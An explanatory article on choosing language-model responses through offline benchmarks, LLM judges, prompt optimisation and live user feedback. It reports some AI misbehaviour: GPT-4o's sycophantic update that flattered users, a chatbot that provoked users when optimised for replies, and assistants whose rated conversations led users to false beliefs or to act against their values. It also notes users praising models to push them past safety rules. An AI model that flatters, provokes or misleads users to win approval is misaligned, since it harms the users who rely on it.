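# Online user feedback and offline evaluation for selecting language model responses

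## What is being chosen, and who judges it

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can produce many answers to the same question. Suppose a student asks one to explain recursion, the programming technique in which a function calls itself. It could reply with a formal definition, a joke about a dictionary entry that reads "recursion: see recursion", or a few lines of code that compute a factorial. All of these can be correct, so someone, or a rule someone wrote, has to determine which one the student sees.

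Developers can judge a language model's possible answers in two broad ways. In offline evaluation, they score the answers in advance, using answer keys, hired raters or another language model. In online evaluation, they show the answers to people using the product and record how those people react. The two methods produce different data and can favour different answers. How much that matters depends on what the developer is choosing.

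### Three decisions

The recursion example is the smallest version of the problem, choosing one response for one user. *A Multi-Agent Conversational Bandit Approach to Online Evaluation and Selection* (Dai, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studies this version. Different prompts first generate a large but finite collection of responses, the candidate set. A program then picks from that set for a particular person and learns from each reaction, using a bandit algorithm (a method that finds the best option by trying options out). The paper also uses recursion as its example. Once a user has said which coding style they like, the program can choose the next answer better. A mistake does little harm here, because if a student who wanted code gets a joke, the next answer can be different.

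A developer can also change the system prompt, the instructions at the start of every user's conversation, which most users never see. The new prompt might tell the model to explain any programming concept with a code sample first, so a student who wanted a definition would also get code. Before making such a change, the developer needs to know how it affects responses to everything people ask, including questions unrelated to programming.

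The largest decision is whether to release a new version of the model itself. Retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways that its developers did not intend or think to check. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished rolling out on a Friday in April 2025. Over the weekend, the company saw that the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous model version, which took around 24 hours.

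OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference". A choice made for one student can be right for that student, but any choice made for everyone will disappoint some people, so the developer also has to decide how to weigh one group's satisfaction against another's.

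### Offline and online evaluation

Offline evaluation uses fixed material (a list of questions, a store of saved answers, or both) and no live user. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) describes its usual form, in which the evaluator puts benchmark questions to the model one at a time and the model keeps no memory between questions. This produces a table of scores, such as the share of questions the model got right, a mark for each response, or a winner for each pair. Another team can rerun the same test on another model, and the test can cover answers that no developer would want to try out on the public.

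Online evaluation produces a log of which answer each user saw and what they did next, so it records reactions only to answers that users received. If the student is shown the joke, nobody learns how the same student would have reacted to the code at that moment.

An A/B test gets around the gap by comparing groups of users. The developer randomly assigns each user to one of two or more versions and compares results such as the share of messages that get a thumbs-up. Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance before the test starts, so a difference in results too large for chance to explain must come from the versions. The groups often have to be very large. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a production test in which each of three model variants answered at least a million prompts.

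This drawback is why developers rarely choose one method alone. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), a paper on software that suggests items such as films or products, describes evaluation in practice as a funnel, in which offline estimates remove most candidates and only a few reach a live experiment. Experiments on real users can need millions of people to detect a small effect, run for weeks and give some of those people a worse product in the meantime. The "offline A/B testing" of the title involves no live users. Instead, a language model reads a user's history and predicts which of two lists that user would prefer. OpenAI described a similar sequence for ChatGPT, in which offline tests of coding, mathematics, chat and personality, hands-on trials by its own experts, and safety checks came before an A/B test on a small number of users.

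A funnel of this kind depends on the answer scored offline resembling the answer users will get. To test this, Wang and colleagues recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted 13 fixed prompts into their own logged-in accounts and sent back the replies. They also gave the prompts repeatedly to the same models with no account attached. When the prompt asked for recommendations of companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without an account, compared with 35% in users' accounts. Personal accounts can carry stored memories and past activity, which alter the reply.

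Wang and colleagues call this field evaluation. It was not online evaluation in the sense above, because the participants did not rate anything. The size of the gap is also partly due to the choice of prompts. Nine of the 13 asked for open-ended recommendations, and the researchers picked the other four because their answers already varied offline. Even so, a developer could carefully score a recommendation that most users never receive.

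### Kinds of judge

Users can judge an answer deliberately or without meaning to. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up, an emoji or a vote between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models from people's preferences, gives the example of ChatGPT showing a user two completions side by side and asking them to choose. Some companies train on such votes, and others use them only to compare models. A side-by-side vote differs from an A/B test, in which each person normally sees one version and doesn't know there is another.

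Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer reads as a rating. Lambert's examples are asking for a new answer, closing the tab and writing an angry message. Implicit feedback requires no extra effort from the user, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) give this as their reason for studying it in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, since a request for a rating can interrupt what the person was doing. They looked for feedback in existing chat logs. A typed correction such as "no, I meant Python" is also implicit feedback, because the user writes it to get a better answer and the developer then treats it as a rating.

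Some remarks of this kind help with only one of the three decisions. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. This is very useful for choosing that person's next recipe, but it is a poor reason to make every pasta recipe vegan. In the study, a language model classified critical remarks from real conversations and labeled 47.9% of them as containing something that should apply to everyone asking the same question. A human checker agreed with 86.1% of the labels in a sample.

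The judge can also be a language model, called an LLM judge, that scores or compares responses. In the common pairwise form, the developer gives it a question, two answers and written instructions, and it selects one of the answers or a tie. LLM judges are popular in offline evaluation because developers can run thousands of these comparisons in the time a few human raters would need to read the material.

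An LLM judge may miss what a user would have noticed at once. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer. A larger and a smaller model each rewrote the answers twice, once with the user's objection in view and once without it. The researchers then picked out the pairs in which only the rewrite that used the objection had fixed the problem, and asked an LLM judge to compare the two without seeing the objection. It preferred the repaired answer in 34% of the larger model's pairs and 54% of the smaller model's. (The judge could also call a tie, so a coin flip is the wrong yardstick for these figures.)

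One weakness of the experiment is that a language model also decided which rewrites had fixed the problem, and on real conversations its decisions matched a human annotator's only slightly better than chance. They matched closely on a second set of answers, in which the researchers had planted the errors themselves. On that set, the judge preferred the repaired answer in 55% of the larger model's pairs and 81% of the smaller model's. The blind spot therefore seems real, but its size on genuine complaints is uncertain.

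### The other meaning of "online"

Papers on training use "online" in a different sense, which causes a good deal of confusion. In those papers, it usually means that the feedback is on fresh outputs from the model being trained, whether or not a user is present.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, early 2024) uses the term "online feedback" even though the only judge is a machine. At the time, researchers typically collected preferences between pairs of answers before training, often on answers that a different model had written, and then kept the collection fixed. As training went on, the model's own answers looked less and less like the ones in the collection. Guo and colleagues replaced the fixed collection with a loop in which the current model writes two answers to a prompt, a second language model picks the better one, the algorithm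 updates the first model, and the updated model writes the next pair.

Human raters comparing summaries preferred the model trained with online feedback in 64% of cases and the model trained on the fixed collection in 8%, with ties in the rest. That advantage is not due to fresh feedback alone, because the judge also changed. The fixed collection held human preferences, while the online feedback came from a language model much larger than the one being trained. When Guo and colleagues used a judge the same size as the trained model, an automatic evaluator preferred the resulting model to the fixed-collection model in only 36% of comparisons.

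A policy is whatever decides which response a user gets. It may be the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, or a simple rule that picks from a candidate set. On-policy data is data produced by the current version of the policy. What the training papers call online feedback is usually a judgement on on-policy data. Calling it "on-policy feedback" allows "online" to refer only to live users.

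Feedback can be on-policy without coming from live users, as in Guo and colleagues' loop, where a machine judges the responses. Thumbs-up ratings that users gave last month to an older version of an assistant come from live users, but they are off-policy for training this month's version. Feedback could also have both properties, since Guo and colleagues point out that real users could in principle replace the machine judge. However, their model needed about 256,000 samples before its behaviour visibly changed, far more than one person could supply. A crowd could supply them, but the model would then learn the crowd's preferences rather than one person's.

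### From preferences to a score

A reward model, usually a modified language model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. It can therefore score an answer that nobody has voted on, which votes between two other answers do not directly do. Developers commonly train it on pairs of answers in which an annotator has marked the better one.

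The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that also serves to rank players from the results of their matches. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose the reward model gives the code explanation of recursion a score of 1.5 and the formal definition 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people will choose the code in 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

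During training, the annotators' choices are known and the scores are not, so the algorithm adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked the code and 1.31 if the annotator picked the definition, in which case the algorithm moves the two scores closer together.

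The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to both would change nothing, and a score of 1.5 does not mean that an answer is good. Lambert notes that the preferred answer in a pair only has to be better than the alternative and may still be wrong. The 73% could also describe either a population in which every student leans mildly towards code or one in which 73 students in 100 always want code and the other 27 never do. The distinction may not matter much when choosing a single default, but it matters a great deal when choosing an answer for one student.

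In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people want and heavy training can exploit its errors, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

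## Offline evaluation: prompt engineering, fixed response sets and model judges

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Developers can instead change the model's instructions, which is cheaper and easier to undo. They used to do this by rewording a prompt by hand and reading the responses. Software can now reword the prompt, and because it may try hundreds of versions, developers need a way to score them without asking a user each time.

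### Searching for a better prompt

Suppose a developer wants a model to solve school maths problems. The developer starts with some problems whose answers are known and a simple prompt, such as "Solve the problem." A language model writes several alternative prompts. The model that will do the task answers the problems under each prompt, and a program checks the answers against the key and keeps the prompt with the most correct answers. The prompt-writing model then produces variations on that prompt, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out or the scores stop rising.

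Methods differ mainly in what information they give the model that writes the prompts. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which this model receives the current prompt and the questions the task model got wrong, and must analyse the failures before proposing a revision. GEPA, an optimiser that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025), also supplies the task model's reasoning and any error messages.

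One of GEPA's prompts was for a system that searches for documents twice before it answers a question. The starting prompt was a single line, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA replaced it with a long set of instructions to use the second search to look for what is missing, because the first usually covers only part of the question. For instance, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the user asked about the wider region, the new query should name the region.

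This analysis of mistakes may matter less than it seems. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tests a search that doesn't use mistakes. The writing model is given a few random examples of the task and asked for a new prompt, which is kept if it scores higher than the best so far. With GPT-4.1-mini, this search matched GEPA's average accuracy over six benchmarks with 55% fewer model runs. GEPA was still more accurate on several tasks that need longer reasoning, including HotpotQA, where it led by six points on questions that require facts from more than one document.

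The tie comes from a single run, and the search budgets varied. When a small search did badly on one benchmark, Chen reported a much larger one instead. The result is better evidence that much of the improvement comes from trying and scoring candidates than that the two methods are equally good.

### The cost of scoring every prompt

Scoring also accounts for most of the expense. In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 205 prompts and tried each one with the small model Mistral-7B on 784 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. Generating the 160,720 answers took 78 hours of computing time on Nvidia A6000 graphics processors. Marking them took very little computing, because a program only had to compare numbers. An LLM judge would have required a second model call for every answer.

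Dai and colleagues cite the 78 hours as a reason to choose responses online instead. This argument is a little unfair, since their own method starts from a set of candidate responses generated offline.

Most of the 160,720 answers are unnecessary if the developer only wants to find the best prompt. A prompt that fails most of its first few dozen problems is very unlikely to win, so there is little point in trying it on the other 700. Zhou and colleagues use a bandit algorithm, UCB-E, that acts on this idea. After each batch of answers, it calculates an optimistic estimate for every prompt:

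optimistic estimate = share correct so far + √(a / number of problems tried).

The constant a controls how much the estimate for a little-tried prompt is raised, and Zhou and colleagues set it to 1. The next problems always go to the prompt with the highest estimate.

Suppose prompt A has solved 11 of 25 problems and prompt B has solved 70 of 100. A's estimate is 0.44 + 0.20 = 0.64 and B's is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80, so the algorithm gives B the next problems. B's estimate will shrink as B answers more problems, but if its accuracy stays around 70%, the estimate will never fall as low as 0.64. The algorithm has in effect eliminated A after 25 problems instead of 784.

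Prompts with similar accuracy are harder to separate. With a = 1, dropping a weaker prompt takes roughly 1/gap² problems, where the gap is how far its accuracy is behind the best. This means about 25 problems for a prompt 20 points behind, but a prompt two points behind would need 2,500, more than three times as many as are available.

This is why the savings vary. Zhou and colleagues report that their methods typically needed only 5–15% of the full set of evaluations. The 205 maths prompts were the hardest of their six collections, and finding the best one reliably took more than 20%, or over 32,000 answers. (When prompts are that close, though, picking the second best does little harm.)

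A second way to save model calls is to predict scores. If two prompts have succeeded and failed on the same problems so far, one's results help predict the other's. Wrong predictions could lead to the wrong choice, so Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, correct the average using the difference between each new real score and its prediction. Their method needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. Such savings matter more as tests get longer. The paper mentions a recent comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents that cost about $40,000.

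### Whether the winning prompt is really better

The top score in a large prompt search is partly luck. For example, a developer might test 100 prompts on 20 problems each, when every prompt solves 70% of problems in the long run. If the prompts' results are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one prompt will solve 18 or more. A developer who picked that prompt would expect at least 90% accuracy but average 70% on new problems.

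Developers usually protect against this by splitting the questions into three sets. The optimiser learns from mistakes on the training set, the prompt is chosen by its score on the validation set, and the developer uses the test set only once, to measure the chosen prompt. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) report that over 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 points on test questions. In a separate check, test accuracy was 95.3% when they let the optimiser learn from the test questions and 73.4% when they withheld those questions.

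A prompt that improves results overall can still make some answers worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and specialist knowledge, the optimised prompts for GPT-4o-mini corrected 31 of 393 answers but made 23 correct answers wrong. The average score reflects only the net gain of eight. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 500 research tasks, on topics that were not used in the optimisation. The new prompt did better on 287 tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66. Agents' results vary from run to run, so some of the 147 would probably have got worse even without a change of prompt.

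Prompt optimisation often brings no gain. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisation methods on four tasks, three times each, with the model Claude Haiku 4.5. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored below the unoptimised one. The average losses were under a point, so "coin flip" mostly means that optimisation made no difference.

The exception was a task that called for a structured output format, which the model could produce but did not use by default. All six methods raised the average score on this task, and the three that raised it most, by 6.4 to 6.8 points, had all discovered the format. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest first writing 10 to 20 prompts, comparing the best with the original on 20 new questions, and skipping the full search if the gain is under two points. However, 20 questions are far too few to measure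 a two-point gain, and Zhang and colleagues themselves blame the failed searches on this kind of noise.

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) finds that the best prompt on one benchmark often loses its advantage on another. This is a particular problem for system prompts, which have to work for everything people ask.

### Tests built from real requests

GSM8K has an answer key, but few people use a chatbot mainly for school maths. For more typical questions, benchmark designers now draw on two public collections of chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which each contain around a million real conversations. *K-Bench* (2026) describes WildBench, whose designers picked 1,024 difficult tasks from more than a million logs. Most of these tasks have no single right answer, so an LLM judge marks each response against a checklist written for that task.

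Arena-Hard-Auto takes 500 prompts largely from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors type a question, see answers from two models and vote for one. A model judge compares each new model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings, at a cost of $20 per model. This agreement is on the overall ranking of models, which a judge can get right even if it often disagrees with individual visitors, as long as the disagreements roughly cancel out.

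*Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, simplifies marking by splitting the assessment of each answer into yes-or-no questions. Each decision is small enough for a cheaper judge model to make, and testing a model costs about $2.10.

Evaluations of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, have to trade realism against reliable marking. RealClawBench rebuilds the working environments for 281 tasks from real developers' sessions, so that a program can check whether the agent succeeded. The best of 14 models solved 65.8%. However, the benchmark includes only tasks that someone can write a program to check. K-Bench keeps scientists' requests unchanged and relies on judges for all the marking.

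A developer can use a fixed set of responses as well as a fixed set of questions. For a common query such as the recursion example, experts could check every candidate answer before any student sees one, and their marks would stay useful for as long as the answers did. A reward model could score the same set more cheaply, though its scores may become less reliable as users and models change. Researchers also use stored responses to test model judges. Human experts compare pairs of saved answers, and the researchers check whether the judge prefers the same ones.

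### How far to trust an LLM judge

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran this kind of test on 21 judges, the newest released in March 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgements. Their three sets of stored answers included MT-Bench, which records human experts' preferences between two answers, and JudgeBench, which pairs an objectively correct answer with an incorrect one.

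On MT-Bench, the judges looked much alike. When the experts had a preference, the judges agreed with it between 79% and 85% of the time. On JudgeBench, where guessing would get about half right, they ranged from 65% to 96%. The contrast between two of them is especially clear:

| Judge | Agreement with experts' preferences (MT-Bench) | Agreement on which answer is correct (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
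| GPT-4o | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% |

GPT-4o was poor at checking facts, but a developer who validated it only on preferences could easily have trusted it with that task. The best recent judges check facts much better. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so some might do better still in normal use.

Percentages like these include agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction:

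κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench, judges with about 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance, but chance explains only part of it. They put chance agreement at about a third, which would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Ties probably account for the rest, because the percentages leave out pairs that the experts called equal, while kappa seems to include them. If so, the judges are reasonably good at finding a clear winner but much worse at recognising ties, which is a serious weakness for a developer comparing two similar prompts.

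Judges also have biases unrelated to quality. The best established is position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second). Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should have chosen each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost did, but Qwen 3 8B, a small model, chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen was also the most consistent judge in the study, giving nearly identical verdicts when it saw the same pair again, so repeating a test doesn't reveal position bias the way swapping the order does.

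Preference for longer answers seems to have faded in this study, where length had almost no correlation with any judge's verdict. But *Judging the Judges* (2026), which included answers padded with filler, found that most of its judges still favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. The two studies measured the bias differently, so a developer would have to check the particular judge and instructions in use.

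A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. Zhou and colleagues worried about this with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the clear winner, so they made a second version of the data without that model. *BabelJudge* (2026) reports that judges become much less reliable in languages with little training data, although most benchmarks are only in English. A judge that does well on all these checks can still miss what bothered a particular user, as happened with the repaired answers in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment.

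### Problems that users cannot report

Despite these weaknesses, there are things only offline tests can do well. A user who asks for help with a maths problem often can't tell whether the answer is right, which is why they asked. An answer key can. And because the questions stay the same, a developer can see exactly which answers changed between Monday's version and Tuesday's. (This does require the model to hold still. Norman and colleagues note that companies sometimes update hosted models without announcing it.)

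Some failures never appear in the conversation. One of Mitra and Mahmud's benchmarks, PUPA, tests systems that remove private details from a user's request before sending it to an outside model. The user sees the final answer but not the outgoing request, so a thumbs-up doesn't show whether their details leaked. The offline score measures both answer quality and leakage. With GPT-4.1 Mini, prompt optimisation raised the share of test requests that passed from 45% to 71%, although there were only 38 test requests.

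Offline evaluation can also catch rare harms. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about drug doses in one conversation out of 100,000. A live test with a million conversations would produce about ten such answers, and the people who received them might rate them highly for sounding confident. Before release, a pharmacist could write 500 questions about doses and check every answer. But an offline test won't include dangers that nobody anticipated.

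### Whether people use the model that was tested

Offline evaluation assumes that the model will behave in the product as it did in the test. The most direct check of this assumption is the experiment with the Tesla recommendations, in which Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash with and without users' accounts. Participants opened a new chat for each prompt, so any personalization had to come from stored memories, instructions or past activity.

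Users' accounts gave more varied answers than the offline runs did to all nine recommendation questions. People in different cities should get different restaurant recommendations, so this variation alone is no cause for alarm. Variation on the benchmark questions is more troubling because the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. On one medical question from MMLU, users' accounts together produced all four possible answers, a wider spread than in the offline runs.

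The researchers had deliberately chosen benchmark questions with unstable answers, so this one is weak evidence of how common the problem is. To find out, they ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users, because real users would have cost too much. Before each question, they inserted either a stranger's chat history from WildChat or a short invented profile. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for the simulated users than in any of its offline runs. On 23% of the questions, at least one chat history led GPT-4o mini to give an answer that had not appeared in ten offline attempts.

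The scores varied between simulated users by about 3.7 points, the gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. Wang and colleagues conclude that personalisation could completely reorder such a ranking. That would require personalisation to affect some models more than others, and they tested only two models.

The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. Half of the 1,606 people who started the survey dropped out, many because they didn't want to log in or found the chatbot slow. A chat product also has its own system prompt, which the offline requests lacked, so not every difference is due to personal data. A stranger's unrelated conversation may also distract a model more than a user's own history would. The study does show that a lead of about one point on a benchmark is weak evidence about which model will be more accurate for real users.

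Prompts can create a similar gap between benchmarks and actual use. Benchmarks often give every model the same prompt, whereas a company would tune the prompt for the model it had chosen. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) reports that tuning the prompt for each model changed both the rankings and the final choice of model, but it did not repeat the runs to see how much of the change was due to chance. A fairer offline comparison would tune each model's prompt, then test the models on new questions.

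Wang and colleagues also suggest adding simulated users to standard benchmarks. In their data, however, the invented profiles tended to produce even more variety than the real accounts did, so a developer would first have to adjust the simulation until its answers resembled those that real users receive.

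## What a live user's reaction shows

Real users provide reactions that a simulation can only estimate, but those reactions need interpretation. Suppose the student who asked about recursion gets a friendly explanation with a neat factorial function, and presses thumbs-up before running the code. The function has no stopping condition, so it will call itself until the program crashes. A beginner couldn't have told that it was wrong without running it, so the log records a thumbs-up for an answer that the student liked but that didn't help.

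Ratings also depend on which users choose to give them. An answer might satisfy 9,000 of the 10,000 people who receive it. If one satisfied user in 200 presses thumbs-up and one dissatisfied user in 20 presses thumbs-down, the log will contain 45 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down. Only 47% of the ratings are then positive, although the answer satisfied 90% of users. The approval rate may still be useful for comparing two versions of a model, provided the new version doesn't change who rates.

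### Five kinds of reaction

| Reaction | How often developers get it | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | On very few answers | Approval or disapproval | Few people rate, and they may be unusual |
| Other emoji | Whenever a user adds one | Warmth or amusement | May reflect the mood of the chat |
| Continuing the chat | After every answer | Whether the user had more to write | Interest and frustration look the same |
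| Accepting or keeping an edit | On every suggestion | Whether the text seemed usable | Depends on the user's habits |
| Written follow-up | After some answers | What was wrong, and sometimes how to fix it | Someone has to interpret it |

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the logs of a coding assistant used inside Google. Over nine weeks, the 372 programmers studied rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that 1–3% of users leave such ratings. The share of users who rate should be higher than the share of turns rated, since a user needs to rate only one turn to be counted.

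On social apps, a thumbs-up is one emoji among several. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried to predict five reactions: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user carried on chatting within ten minutes. Only the thumbs-up and the continued chat were reliable enough for them to keep. (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* used hearts instead.)

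Coding tools can show whether a programmer accepts suggested code, which looks closer to actual usefulness, but the acceptance rate partly measures the developer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions went disproportionately to developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past. A programmer can also accept a suggestion and rewrite it a minute later, so suggested code that stays in place is better evidence. Neither measure helps much with a chatbot, because there is often nothing to accept.

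Continuing the chat is the most plentiful signal and probably the hardest to interpret. In the Google logs, conversations lasted about ten turns when the programmer sounded unhappy, compared with six when they sounded happy and four when they sounded neutral. Many of the unhappy programmers presumably kept typing because they still didn't have what they needed.

In an older experiment, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot, to study what can happen when a chatbot tries to keep people talking (*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*). For each type of user reaction, they trained a classifier to predict whether a message would draw it. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate messages and sent the one the classifier scored highest.

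| Messages chosen to draw... | Lead over the original chatbot in crowdworkers' votes | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| any reply | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| a reply of 20 words or more | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| a joyful reply of five words or more | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot provoked people into answering. The percentages seem to come from about 200 messages per version, so the small differences in unfriendliness could be chance. The gap in controversial messages between the "any reply" and "joyful reply" versions is too large to be chance. A signal chosen for convenience changed how the chatbot behaved, and the crowdworkers did not like it any better.

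### What people write next

A written follow-up can carry much more information than a button press. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by planting errors in good answers and asking models to repair them. A small model repaired 49% of the errors with no feedback and about 60% when told only "wrong", which is about as informative as a thumbs-down. It repaired 66% when the feedback named the problem ("seems like a step is missing") and 81% when the feedback gave the correction.

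How often users write such things depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of the programmers' messages and found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative. They first had to remove pasted error messages, which the model kept misclassifying as anger. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, and classified 17% of the follow-ups as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neither.

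Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in about 90% of messages after the first. The sample was small and contained many long conversations, but the main difference is their definition of negative feedback, which includes rephrased requests and requests for something the answer had left out. One of their examples is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?"

Peng and colleagues interpreted some of these messages in the opposite way, treating a relevant follow-up question as a sign of interest and so as mildly positive feedback on the previous answer. A student who replies "what happens when n is zero?" could be complaining about a gap or enjoying the lesson, and the two studies' methods would tend to give that reply opposite labels.

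People who share a set of guidelines can label follow-ups fairly consistently. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.72 for the two researchers who checked the Google messages and 0.74 for those who sorted the public chats into positive, negative and neither. Broader judgements are harder to make consistently. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on an OpenAI study, gives a kappa of only 0.13 for people judging the quality of an interaction.

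Developers could also track users' behavior beyond what they type. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers, and their eye movements through webcams, as they read chatbot answers. Reward models given only the text predicted which of two answers a worker would prefer about 55% of the time, and adding the movement data raised this to 64%. The improvement may be somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the most useful measurements using the full data, including the parts they later tested on. Mouse movements mattered most for long answers, which people had to scroll through.

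### Liking an answer and knowing whether it is right

The workers picked topics they had probably heard of but did not know well, and modern chatbots rarely make mistakes that a newcomer would notice. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, predicted their choices little better than chance. Their votes were real preferences, but a developer could learn very little from them about which answer was more accurate.

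Nam and colleagues point out that a programmer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. Judging whether the answer helped usually requires a later observation, such as whether the code ran. The researchers made a crude observation of this kind by checking whether programmers came back to the assistant over the next four weeks. Happier programmers were more likely to return, but the correlation was only 0.15.

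Users can also praise a model to influence what it does next. In one of the public chat logs, Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were lower in quality than average. Many of these requests were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and the user praised the model to encourage it to go further. Other users may say thanks only to be polite, as when customers thank an agent that has failed to do what they asked.

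*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. It looked for conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, replacing their moral judgement with the model's, or leading them to act against their own values. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

Ratings fell only when the user could see that something had gone wrong. Conversations in which users had acted on the assistant's advice, and often expressed regret, had far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative messages the assistant had drafted, and wrote afterwards "it wasn't me". But conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false had more thumbs-up ratings than average. A user whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy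 theory thinks the answer was good.

The study can't show that users preferred the risky replies, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful ones. The ratings also covered whole conversations and came only from users who chose to rate them. Even so, if users generally noticed these risks and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower.

### Four biases in Meta's data

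Nie and colleagues turned reactions into scores by training user-signal models, each of which reads the conversation and the latest reply and predicts the probability of a particular reaction, such as a thumbs-up. In a small study, the models for thumbs-up and continued chats broadly agreed with a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices. But the team found four biases that made the predictions unsafe to use directly as a training target.

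Feedback on a helpful response can be delayed. Suppose a user asks an AI character to plan a birthday party, and the character asks how old the child is. The user answers without rating the question, then gives a thumbs-up to the full plan in the next message, which is only good because the character asked. A model trained on these ratings learns to favour long answers over clarifying questions, so it guesses the child's age instead of asking.

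Ratings also cluster at the end of conversations. A user who has enjoyed a chat may press thumbs-up on the last message, which is often something like "thank you, have a good night". The rating is then recorded as approval of that message, even though the user was rating the whole chat. Nie and colleagues link this to the flattery that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

A third bias arises because the share of positive reactions varies by task. The Meta team gives romantic role-play and image generation as examples. Suppose 90% of ratings for role-play and 60% of those for images are positive, and each task supplies half of all ratings. A model could then rank a liked reply above a disliked one 70% of the time, counting ties as half, without learning anything about the quality of replies. It would only have to recognise the task and give every role-play message the same high score and every image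 the same low one.

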